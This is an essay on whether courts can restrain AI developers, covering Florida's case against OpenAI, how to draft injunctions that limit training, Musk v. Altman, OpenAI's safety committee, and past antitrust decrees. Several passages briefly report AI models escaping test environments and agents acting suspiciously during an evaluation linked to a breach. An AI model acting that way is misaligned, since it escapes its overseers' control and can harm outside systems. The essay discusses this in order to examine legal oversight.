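Florida's deception law applies to "trade or commerce", which the statute defines mainly as advertising, offering and providing goods or services. Training a model that no customer has seen is hard to fit into that definition. California's unfair competition law is broader on this point, since training is plainly a business practice even before there is a product. Florida's law also excludes claims for personal injury or death, so the gravest allegations in the complaint have to rest on negligence, product liability or nuisance.

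Public nuisance law could fill the gap in Florida, but the state's courts have been reluctant to extend it. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), an appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance suit against gun makers, who no longer controlled the guns when criminals used them. The court saw the county's demand for safer designs as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. Trial judges elsewhere in Florida must normally follow such a ruling unless another appeals court disagrees.

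Unlike a gun maker, OpenAI can change or switch off what it has made, because it runs its models on computers it controls during training and usually after release. Florida can also point to recent successes elsewhere. In August New Mexico won a $567 million order against Meta to abate a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A California appeals court had earlier held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the remedy was a fund to remove the hazard. That case only modestly supports a limit on future research, which is much more intrusive than making companies pay to clean up old paint.

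### Free speech and federal law

A developer can argue that a chatbot's answers are speech and that an order restricting them violates the First Amendment. The strength of that argument depends on the order. Florida's demand that ChatGPT avoid the first person is probably the state's most vulnerable request, because it would have the court choose the chatbot's words. False advertising, however, has no constitutional protection.

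The state would defend a limit on training as regulating what a machine can do, whatever words it produces. Courts have allowed this kind of distinction for software because code can be both expression and a working tool. In 2025, early in a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Orlando declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. The judge left the question open for later in the case, so Florida can't rely on the ruling for much.

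OpenAI can also argue that federal law overrides the state's claims, which lawyers call pre-emption. It made a related argument when it moved Florida's case to federal court on July 2, on the ground that one count relied on the standards of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, Tom's Hardware reports. Florida called the move "preposterous", and the case is now back in state court in Highlands County. The return settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue there that the federal privacy law pre-empts Florida's version.

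Florida has a good answer on that point, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has allowed state privacy claims that match the federal rules. OpenAI could also invoke section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The state would reply that nobody else wrote ChatGPT's answers. A state order on training would not contradict a federal licensing scheme, because none exists. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but a president's objection alone does not override state law. Pre-emption is therefore weakest against the most ambitious request, at least until Congress legislates.

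### How far one judge can reach

Florida's statute makes injunctions effective throughout the state, but OpenAI does its research elsewhere. A court with authority over a company can often order it to act, or refrain from acting, in other places. However, one state may not simply impose its policy on the rest of the country, and Florida would have to explain why a ruling in Highlands County should delay new models for Californians.

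Florida could narrow its request and ask the judge to forbid only the sale in Florida of any model that OpenAI trained without outside testing. That order would be much safer on appeal, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. But OpenAI could obey the order by withholding the model from Florida and training as before, and a model that escaped during testing could still cause harm in Florida without being sold there.

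The nonprofits chose a better place to sue for this purpose, because most of the companies they are suing are headquartered in or near San Francisco. If their case ends up in federal court, they will face another limit. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges may generally order no more than is needed to give the plaintiffs before them complete relief. The nonprofits would reply that only a general halt can protect them from a risk that everyone shares.

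A judge may also decide that the matter belongs to a legislature or an agency. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let states use federal nuisance law to cap power companies' carbon emissions. The Court noted that judges may not "commission scientific studies or convene groups of experts for advice" as an agency can. A developer could make the same argument in California. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require them to get permission to train, so the legislature arguably considered the problem and chose disclosure.

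Plaintiffs can answer that the power companies won because Congress had already given the subject to the Environmental Protection Agency. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI training, so there may be no agency for a judge to defer to. This is a reasonable argument for hearing the case, but a weaker one for having a judge create a licensing system, and most judges would probably look for a narrower remedy.

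### Writing an order that somebody can obey

If Florida overcomes all this and the judge agrees to limit new models, the order must spell out those limits. Federal Rule 65(d) requires an injunction to give its reasons, state its terms specifically, and describe what it covers without referring the reader to the complaint or another document. Florida's Rule 1.610 is nearly the same, and California's courts require similar clarity. In a dockworkers' case in 1967, the Supreme Court threw out a contempt finding because the judge had ordered a union to comply with an arbitrator's award without making clear what that required. An order to "comply with the evaluator's recommendations" would have the same defect.

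Press accounts of Florida's motion show how easily the meaning shifts. Stan wrote of "independent" guardrails. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, described a halt until "additional safety measures" are in place, which OpenAI's own engineers could supply. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, described a restriction on how ChatGPT operates in Florida, which might leave research alone. Journalists summarise, of course, but OpenAI's lawyers would look for the same gaps. A first draft of the order might be:

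> OpenAI shall develop no new models without independent safeguards.

"New model" fails because a training run produces many saved versions, and a company can also make a small model by training it on a large one's answers. "Independent" might exclude any evaluator that OpenAI pays, or only one that it owns. A "safeguard" could be a filter on ChatGPT's answers, which would do nothing about a model breaking out of a test environment. A better draft would be longer:

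> 1. OpenAI shall not train any model beyond a total of 10²⁶ operations until the evaluator has filed the certificate in paragraph 2. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and the training of any earlier model the new one builds on.
> 2. The evaluator is [named organisation]. It shall run the tests listed here within 30 days of receiving access to the model, and certify whether each result is below the limit stated beside it.
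> 3. OpenAI shall report to the court, under seal and within 72 hours of discovery, any case in which a model enters an outside computer system without permission.

The compute threshold, which California's 2025 law also uses, lets a court rely on a calculation instead of a disputed definition. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spend 40% of that capacity on useful work, they reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. An inspector could check this from the company's records. But the threshold measures how much computation went into training rather than how dangerous the model is. OpenAI could stop just below it, and as training methods improve, models below it will be able to do what only larger ones can do now. A judge would have to keep changing the figure, and the parties would argue over each change.

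Naming the evaluator in the order ends the dispute over independence, but gives one organisation a veto over a very valuable project. That organisation might be slow or mistaken, or hope to work for OpenAI later. The judge could let training resume automatically after 30 days without a certificate, but then OpenAI would gain by not cooperating with the evaluator. The order must still list the tests and limits, which are the hardest part to write and the first to go out of date.

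The reporting duty is the least burdensome of the three and the easiest to enforce. But it doesn't prevent anything, and because it covers only what OpenAI discovers, it gives the company a reason to look less carefully. To correct that, the judge would have to require particular monitoring, which again means specifying how the laboratory works.

### Apple's easier case

Apple's dispute with OpenAI shows the kind of order judges are comfortable with. Apple sued in July, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information about unreleased products to OpenAI. In August it asked for an order to stop OpenAI and two former employees from "accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing" the information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). In *Apple is getting this wrong*, OpenAI called the request unnecessary,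 saying it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets.

Before filing the motion, Apple offered not to file it if OpenAI accepted five conditions, 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI agreed to stop accessing the information, stop using it and preserve evidence. It would not agree to forensic inspections of devices and accounts or to a search of its own systems for Apple's material, so the remaining disagreement was over who could check OpenAI's compliance.

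At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less keen on an inspection of every device and repository that held Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the company wanted to limit the inspection to a small number of employees.

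OpenAI agreed at the same hearing not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. It also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Davila does not appear to have issued the injunction by early December. He had ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its employees' devices and its recruitment by late October, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

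Courts are used to issuing such orders. In April another federal judge in California granted an injunction against using or disclosing confidential data in a dispute between two AI data companies, as Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports. The information already exists, the plaintiff can list it, and an examiner can look for copies. Obeying also places little burden on an honest defendant. Judges still require proper evidence of wrongdoing. Judge Rita Lin dismissed a similar suit by Elon Musk's xAI because asking a new employee about past work is not encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

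Florida's proposed limit on new models has almost none of these advantages. Continuous access to OpenAI's training systems would be a much larger demand than inspecting every relevant device, which was already a huge one in a case about stolen files.

### When courts disagree about the same company

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much the outcome can depend on which law a judge applies. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both designations.

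In August 2026 a federal court in California found one of the two designations to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

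The rulings do not strictly contradict each other. Judges routinely decide questions about motive, such as whether officials punished a company for what it said. But they tend to defer to the government on predictions, such as whether a supplier will endanger military systems, as the Supreme Court deferred to the Navy's officers in *Winter*. Anthropic could therefore win on the first question and lose on the second with much the same facts.

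This deference could matter in the safety suits even though the Pentagon is not a party, because the federal government can file its views in a case between others. If it told a judge that a halt would make the United States lose its lead in military AI, the judge would probably give that considerable weight in assessing the public interest. An outside evaluator with a veto might also worry the Pentagon, because one more organisation could then hold back a model the military wanted to use.

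## Can a court remove a company's leaders or undo its structure?

Even a well-drafted limit on training leaves the same executives in charge of obeying it. In *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Elon Musk asked federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to undo the October 2025 restructuring that had given the company a more conventional form. Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the judge never ruled on either request.

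### What Musk claimed and wanted

Musk, Altman, Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk gave it about $38 million and left the board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it by 2023. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI a year later.

His complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. He also asked for a preliminary injunction against the planned restructuring, which Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 after calling his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. Only two of the 26 claims were left for trial, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported, along with a related accusation against Microsoft:

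- Breach of charitable trust. People who accept money for a specific charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that he had paid for a nonprofit that would develop AI safely and share it openly, and that Altman and Brockman had moved its staff and intellectual property into a business. OpenAI replied that his gifts came with no strings attached.
- Unjust enrichment. This is a claim for restitution, in which someone who has gained unfairly must hand over the gain. Musk's lawyers pointed to Brockman's stake in the for-profit company, worth about $30 billion.
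- Aiding and abetting. Musk accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach through its investments.

Attorneys general normally enforce charitable trusts, and donors have only limited rights to do so. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case in 2025.

Musk changed his demands shortly before the trial. In January he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay him between $79 billion and $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). In April he said that he wanted nothing for himself. Most of his new requests appear in Law360's *Musk Wants Altman Out, Not To Boost 'Himself Personally'*. He asked the court to:

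- remove Altman and Brockman as officers and directors;
- make them give the OpenAI charity their equity and other personal gains from the for-profit business;
- return everyone else's gains from the conversion, including Microsoft's, to the charity;
- unwind the for-profit business and turn OpenAI back into a public charity;
- require OpenAI to honour its founding commitments to safety and open research.

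Mekelburg and Burnson reported a total of $134 billion, while Goldman (2026) reported $150 billion in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI (2026) objected in a court filing that Musk had "abandoned the only remedy he has pursued" and replaced it with legally improper ones.

The last request would have drawn the court into decisions about AI safety. Safety and openness can conflict, because anyone who downloads a dangerous model can remove its safeguards. If Gonzalez Rogers had ordered OpenAI to honour its commitments to both, she would eventually have had to decide which took priority.

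### Three weeks of trial, two hours of deliberation

Gonzalez Rogers arranged for a jury to advise her on liability and kept the decision on remedies for herself. The jury was only advisory because judges traditionally decide claims of this kind.

The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors heard about OpenAI's early days, Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 and a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company without Musk. They heard very little about whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said there might one day be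 a federal trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

On the morning of May 18 the jury went out to deliberate, and Gonzalez Rogers began hearing evidence on remedies in the meantime. Musk's first witness, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, explained how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. About an hour into his testimony, the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had a verdict. The nine jurors had unanimously found that Musk missed the three-year deadline for his claims. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding at once and dismissed the case against all the defendants, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. (The Daily Journal and Law360 disagree about whether the jury reached the claim against Microsoft, but she dismissed that too.)

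The verdict left the main questions open. Nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should have counted against him. The judge also didn't decide whether she could remove the leaders of a Delaware nonprofit or undo a restructuring that two attorneys general had agreed not to oppose.

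Unwinding the restructuring would have been much harder than removing two people. By May investors valued OpenAI at around $852 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, the nonprofit held about 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Many of those investors were not defendants and had done nothing wrong. The judge could have tried to convert their shares into the limited profit rights that earlier investors held, or made OpenAI buy them out, but either would probably have led to years of further lawsuits. Judges often prefer to award money in such cases, and Gonzalez Rogers might well have ordered payments to the nonprofit and left the company's structure in place.

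Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. As of early December, there seems to be no report that he has filed, perhaps because a party can usually appeal only after the judge has resolved every claim. His antitrust claims could still go to a second phase. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, noted that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI will make those claims no easier to prove.

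If Musk appeals, the jury's verdict will carry little formal weight. Advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The Ninth Circuit would review the judge's own findings and overturn a finding of fact only if it was clearly wrong. If Musk won the appeal, the case would return to the trial court in Oakland, which would still have to decide whether anyone breached a trust before it could consider removing anyone.

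### The legal routes to removal

Other plaintiffs could try suing under other laws. OpenAI, like many American companies, is incorporated in Delaware, so several of these claims would go to that state's Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware section 225(a) | A stockholder or director, or an officer whose position is in dispute | That an election, appointment or removal was or was not valid | Declare who holds the office |
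| Delaware section 225(c) | The corporation, or a stockholder suing on its behalf | An earlier judgment for disloyalty or a related felony conviction, bad faith, and irreparable harm if the director stays | Remove a director |
| Delaware section 226 | A stockholder | Usually a deadlock among directors or stockholders, or an abandoned business | Appoint a custodian |
| Federal securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities fraud and unfitness to serve | Bar a person from leading public companies |
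| Charity law | Usually a state attorney general | Misuse of charitable assets or serious breach of duty, depending on the state | Remove leaders and recover assets |

None of these laws mentions dangerous products. Section 225(c) may come closest to covering them, because in Delaware a director's duty of loyalty includes making a good-faith effort to oversee the company's main risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A stockholder in an AI developer could argue that directors who ignored its models' repeated escapes from test environments had breached the same duty.

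This would be slow, because the stockholder would first have to win a judgment that a director had acted in bad faith, then bring a second action to remove that director. Bad faith would be hard to prove, because a company with a safety committee and written incident reports can usually show that it made some effort, even a poor one. Section 225(c) also applies only to directors, so the board could keep a removed director as chief executive.

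Securities bars have a different gap, because they apply only to companies with publicly traded or registered securities, and OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. Once it does, an executive could lose the job for a serious lie to investors about safety, though the legal wrong would be the lie rather than the danger.

### How removal has worked elsewhere

A court that orders the sale of a company may have little control over who ends up in charge, as happened in Delaware's best-known custodianship. TransPerfect, a translation company, was highly profitable, but its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, could no longer work together. They were the only two directors, and each side controlled half of the shares. In 2015 Chancellor Andre Bouchard found that their feud threatened the business with irreparable harm and ordered a custodian to sell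 the company, despite Shawe's objections. The state's supreme court upheld the order in 2017. Shawe then won the auction and bought Elting's half in a 2018 deal that valued the company at $770 million.

The court ended the deadlock, which was its purpose under section 226, by giving full control to one of the two people whose conduct had caused the problem. A custodian selling part of an AI developer would face the same difficulty, because a custodian ordinarily has a duty to get a good price, and the highest bidder might care less about safety than the current owners.

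New York's case against the National Rifle Association is closer to the charity claims against OpenAI. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, sued the gun rights group in 2020 and asked the court to dissolve it. She alleged that its leaders had spent its money on themselves. Judge Joel Cohen dismissed the request for dissolution in 2022, mainly because the alleged wrongs had harmed the organisation and its members, and less drastic remedies could address them. In 2024 a jury found Wayne LaPierre, who had run the group for three decades, liable for misusing its funds, and he had to repay more than $4 million.

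Cohen then barred LaPierre from holding a position of trust at the organisation for ten years. LaPierre had resigned just before the trial, so the bar prevented his return instead of forcing him out. Cohen declined to appoint an outside monitor, which he thought would be costly and disruptive without enough benefit. The bar was easy to enforce because anyone could see whether LaPierre was back in office, whereas a monitor would have had to check continually how the organisation spent its money.

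Musk has himself been the target of such a case. In August 2018 he wrote on Twitter that he had secured funding to take Tesla, the electric car maker he runs, off the stock market. The SEC sued, calling the statement false and misleading, and asked a federal court to bar him from leading any public company. Two days later Musk settled without admitting or denying the allegations. He gave up the chair of Tesla's board for at least three years but stayed on as chief executive, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million. Tesla also had to add two independent directors and supervise his public statements about the company.

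Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, explained that a company's future, and therefore its innocent investors, can depend on particular individuals. The same reasoning would favour Altman, whom many investors regard as essential to OpenAI. Removing Musk from the chair was quick, but controlling what he did as chief executive took repeated negotiation. In 2019, after the settlement, the SEC accused him of contempt over another post, and the two sides agreed on a more detailed list of topics that needed a lawyer's approval.

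### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

California and Delaware used their powers over charities to change OpenAI's structure without a trial. Both states reviewed the 2025 restructuring, and their attorneys general, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose it in return for a series of undertakings. The full terms of California's agreement are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its most important provisions are these:

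- The nonprofit keeps a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the for-profit company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
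- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own powers over the board. Material changes to the safety committee's authority also require advance notice.

Delaware's terms are similar and include advance notice of significant governance changes and at least two nonprofit directors who do not serve on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

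OpenAI has therefore already agreed to an internal body that can stop a model, which Florida is still trying to win in court. The committee has express power to halt releases, but whether it can stop a training run is less clear, even though its general mandate extends to model development and the agreement gives it an approval right over safety matters. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, before any release.

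The agreement is a contract, not a consent decree, so if OpenAI broke it, Bonta would first have to sue in San Francisco's Superior Court and obtain an order. OpenAI has accepted that court's authority in advance. The agreement contains no fines, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Bonta also made his decision conditional on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information. If the company left out something important, he could argue that he is free to challenge the restructuring. Jennings could bring her own case in the Court of Chancery under her power to protect charities.

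A judge could easily recognise some breaches, such as a late notice or an attempt to abolish the committee. Showing that directors had secretly considered profits when making a safety decision would be much harder. The committee could also have every power it was promised and not use it.

There is some evidence that it does. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Musk's trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that has long criticised the restructuring, counted this as compliance. But the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. It was also unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.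 For example, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation on June 27, but advised that it did not need to be stopped.

In September 2026 the nonprofit added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment met the deadline for adding a second director who serves only the nonprofit. According to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, and Bonta's office is investigating the Hugging Face incident. His investigators may be able to find out whether the committee received the information it needed, which the jury in Musk's lawsuit never considered.

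### Would new leaders make an AI company safer?

A new chief executive can make a company much safer. When Paul O'Neill took over the aluminium maker Alcoa in 1987, he made worker safety his first priority, and by 2000 the rate of injuries that made employees miss a day's work had fallen by almost 90%. But Boeing's safety problems continued after its board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in 2019, following two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. In January 2024, under his successor, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing.

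Two companies provide little evidence, but the contrast between them is what one would expect. O'Neill arrived with a safety plan, while removing Muilenburg did not by itself repair the factories. Removing Altman by court order would at best resemble Boeing's removal of Muilenburg. OpenAI's board would choose the successor, who would inherit the same investors, competitors and unfinished models. Altman and Brockman may also be more cautious than their replacements would be. Musk's trial did not settle that question because the judge excluded the subject.

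OpenAI has already had a sudden change of leader. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman resigned the same day. Accounts differ on how much safety concerns influenced the decision. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, although some of the employees who complained about Altman had also raised safety concerns.

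Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned as chief executive on November 22, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without the staff.

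A court order removing Altman would probably have lasted longer than the board's decision did. If a judge had barred him from returning, the directors would have risked contempt by rehiring him, so a staff letter calling for his return would have been pointless. The judge would also have published detailed reasons after a trial, whereas the board gave employees almost none. And because trials take months, OpenAI could have prepared a successor instead of going through two interim chief executives in a few days.

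But such an order would not stop staff from leaving. American courts do not force people to work for an employer, and California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Unless the judge had also restricted where Altman could work, Altman could have gone to Microsoft and taken many of OpenAI's researchers with him. They would then have been building similar models at a company with no charity in control and no independent committee to halt a release, so removing him from OpenAI would not have reduced the danger.

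Employees' shares might keep more of them from leaving today. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. The crisis put that sale at risk, which gave them a financial reason to want Altman back quickly. If a court had ordered his removal, they couldn't have brought him back, and leaving could have reduced the value of their own shares. With the valuation now ten times higher, employees have a strong reason to stay, though competitors can afford to compensate the few researchers they want most.

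A judge mainly concerned with safety might do better to leave Altman in office and protect the people who can overrule him. Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to order that the safety committee receive every serious incident report within a day, have its own technical staff, and be able to stop a training run as well as a release. The current agreement does not clearly require all of this, so he would have to negotiate for some of it or prove a breach serious enough to justify it. Such an order would give OpenAI's employees little reason to quit, and the company could not plausibly argue that obeying it would destroy the business.

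## What happened when judges supervised telephone and software monopolies?

An order like that would have a judge checking on OpenAI for years. Federal judges have done similar work in competition cases against AT&T, Microsoft, Google and Apple. The judge in the AT&T case approved a break-up and then supervised most of the resulting companies himself. In the Microsoft case, the judge relied on a committee of three software experts. The judge in the Google case has set up a larger committee with more duties, and the judge in the Apple case held the company in contempt for getting around her order.

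### The Bell System

Until 1984 AT&T carried nearly all long-distance calls in the United States. Through its subsidiaries, it also ran about 80% of the country's local telephones and made most of the equipment. A competitor such as MCI could build its own long-distance network but still needed AT&T's local lines to reach customers. The federal government sued in 1974, arguing that AT&T used those lines to hold competitors back. The trial began in 1981 before Judge Harold Greene, and the parties settled in January 1982. Greene insisted on some changes to the settlement, such as letting the local companies keep the profitable Yellow Pages directories, and approved it as a consent decree that August.

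On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional ones. AT&T kept long distance, equipment manufacturing and most of its research arm, Bell Labs. The regional companies still had monopolies on local calls, so the decree kept them out of markets where they could do what AT&T had done. They could not offer long distance, make equipment or sell information services, which included voice mail and electronic news. They also had to give every long-distance carrier connections as good as AT&T's.

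Greene had no monitor or committee to help him. The Department of Justice investigated complaints, which came mostly from competitors. A regional company that wanted to enter a forbidden market had to ask for a waiver and show there was no substantial possibility that it could use its monopoly to impede competition there. The department reviewed the request, competitors could object, and Greene decided. The waiver clause was fairly generous for its time. Goldfarb recounts that in 1932 the Supreme Court had said a defendant who wanted to change an antitrust decree needed a "clear showing of grievous wrong".

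Waivers nevertheless became the decree's best-known weakness. Greene had to decide questions such as whether a regional company's mobile network could carry calls across the boundary of a local calling area. A decision might take months in the early years, but by the early 1990s it commonly took years. In *Costs of delay and rent-seeking under the modification of final judgment*, Rubin and Dezhbakhsh (1995) examined the costs of both the delay and rent-seeking, which is the money and effort that companies spend to win a favourable decision or block someone else's. A long-distance carrier that objected to a waiver benefited from every month of delay, even if it eventually lost.

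Voice mail gives some idea of the cost to consumers. The regional companies could not offer it until Greene relaxed the ban on information services in 1988. The economist Jerry Hausman, who often consulted for telephone companies, estimated in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) that by 1994 consumers were gaining about $1.27 billion a year from voice messaging. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, was also responsible for part of the delay.

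Greene also had to predict how markets would develop. In 1987 the Department of Justice, which had negotiated the bans, recommended lifting those on information services and equipment, and he refused. An appeals court told him in 1990 to reconsider the ban on information services and give more weight to the department's economic predictions. He lifted that ban in 1991 but wrote that he would have kept it if the choice had been his. Two years later an appeals court threw out his criminal contempt conviction of NYNEX, one of the regional companies, because the ban had not been clear enough about the service NYNEX was selling. After almost a decade under the decree, the lawyers and the judge still disagreed about what one of its main terms covered.

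The decree's defenders can point to the long-distance market, where AT&T's share of revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to just over half in 1995 while MCI and Sprint built national fibre-optic networks. Prices also fell sharply, though partly because the FCC cut the fees that long-distance carriers paid local companies. MCI had entered the market before the break-up, so some of this competition would probably have developed anyway. But equal connections made it much easier for customers to switch, and the regional companies had little reason to favour AT&T once it no longer owned them.

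The break-up and the equal connections seem to have produced most of the benefit, while deciding requests one at a time caused most of the trouble. But the bans had a purpose, because a regional company that sold long distance would have had the same reason to obstruct MCI that AT&T once had. Congress kept that reasoning when it replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act let a regional company offer long distance to its local customers once it had met a 14-point checklist for opening its network, and it gave the decision to the FCC instead of a judge.

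### Microsoft

In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the Windows operating system and one for the rest of its software. A year later the appeals court reversed the break-up, objecting that he had ordered it without hearing evidence on the remedy. The court also rejected some of the violations he had found and removed him from the case for giving secret interviews to reporters.

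His successor, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved a settlement in November 2002. Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for installing competing software, and it had to let them hide the icon for its web browser. It also had to license its communications protocols, the rules a Windows computer follows when it exchanges messages with a server to log in, print or share files. With good documentation of these rules, another company could write server software that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did.

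The settlement created a technical committee to check compliance. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. In November 2002, the plaintiffs asked the court to appoint Harry Saal and Franklin Fite, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Microsoft Corporation Settlement Information*, and Edward Stritter was nominated in January 2003.

Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it inside access, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute credits for the committee's success. But the members could not testify in court or order Microsoft to do anything, and nobody could use their findings as evidence against the company. These limits probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but the plaintiffs had to prove any violation by other means. The committee helped the plaintiffs enforce the decree. In an earlier Microsoft case, a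 special master was to report to the judge instead, but an appeals court removed him.

Microsoft could easily follow most of the rules on its dealings with computer makers. Documenting its protocols was much harder, because a description can run to thousands of pages and still leave out a detail that a program needs to work. *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2006), from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes two projects that the committee and Craig Hunt, an expert for a group of states led by California, ran to find out whether the documents were complete. In one, engineers tried to build working software from the documentation, which was a far better test than taking Microsoft's word that it was complete.

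The test revealed many faults, but only Microsoft could correct them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the plaintiffs worried in early 2006 that the company could not use the committee's findings to improve the documents quickly enough. Microsoft also offered licensees its Windows server source code, which helped, but programmers who have to work out a protocol from code still lack a reliable description of it. In May the company agreed to extend the protocol part of the decree by two years. It also promised a laboratory where licensees could test their software, and a specification for how its staff would write the documents (Microsoft, 2006). It then had several hundred people rewrite the documents.

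The rest of the decree was due to expire in November 2007. Seven plaintiffs, including the District of Columbia, wanted another five years. eWeek's *Microsoft Gets Two More Years of Court Oversight* reports that Kollar-Kotelly granted two because of an "extreme and unforeseen delay" in the documentation. All sides later asked for another 18 months, and the decree ended in May 2011. CodeGuru's *DoJ May OK Microsoft to Collect Protocol Royalties* reports that by then the plaintiffs had judged the documentation "substantially complete". People had downloaded it more than 512,000 times since Microsoft put it online for free in 2008, and 50 companies had licensed the related patents, according to a late status report from the U.S. Department of Justice.

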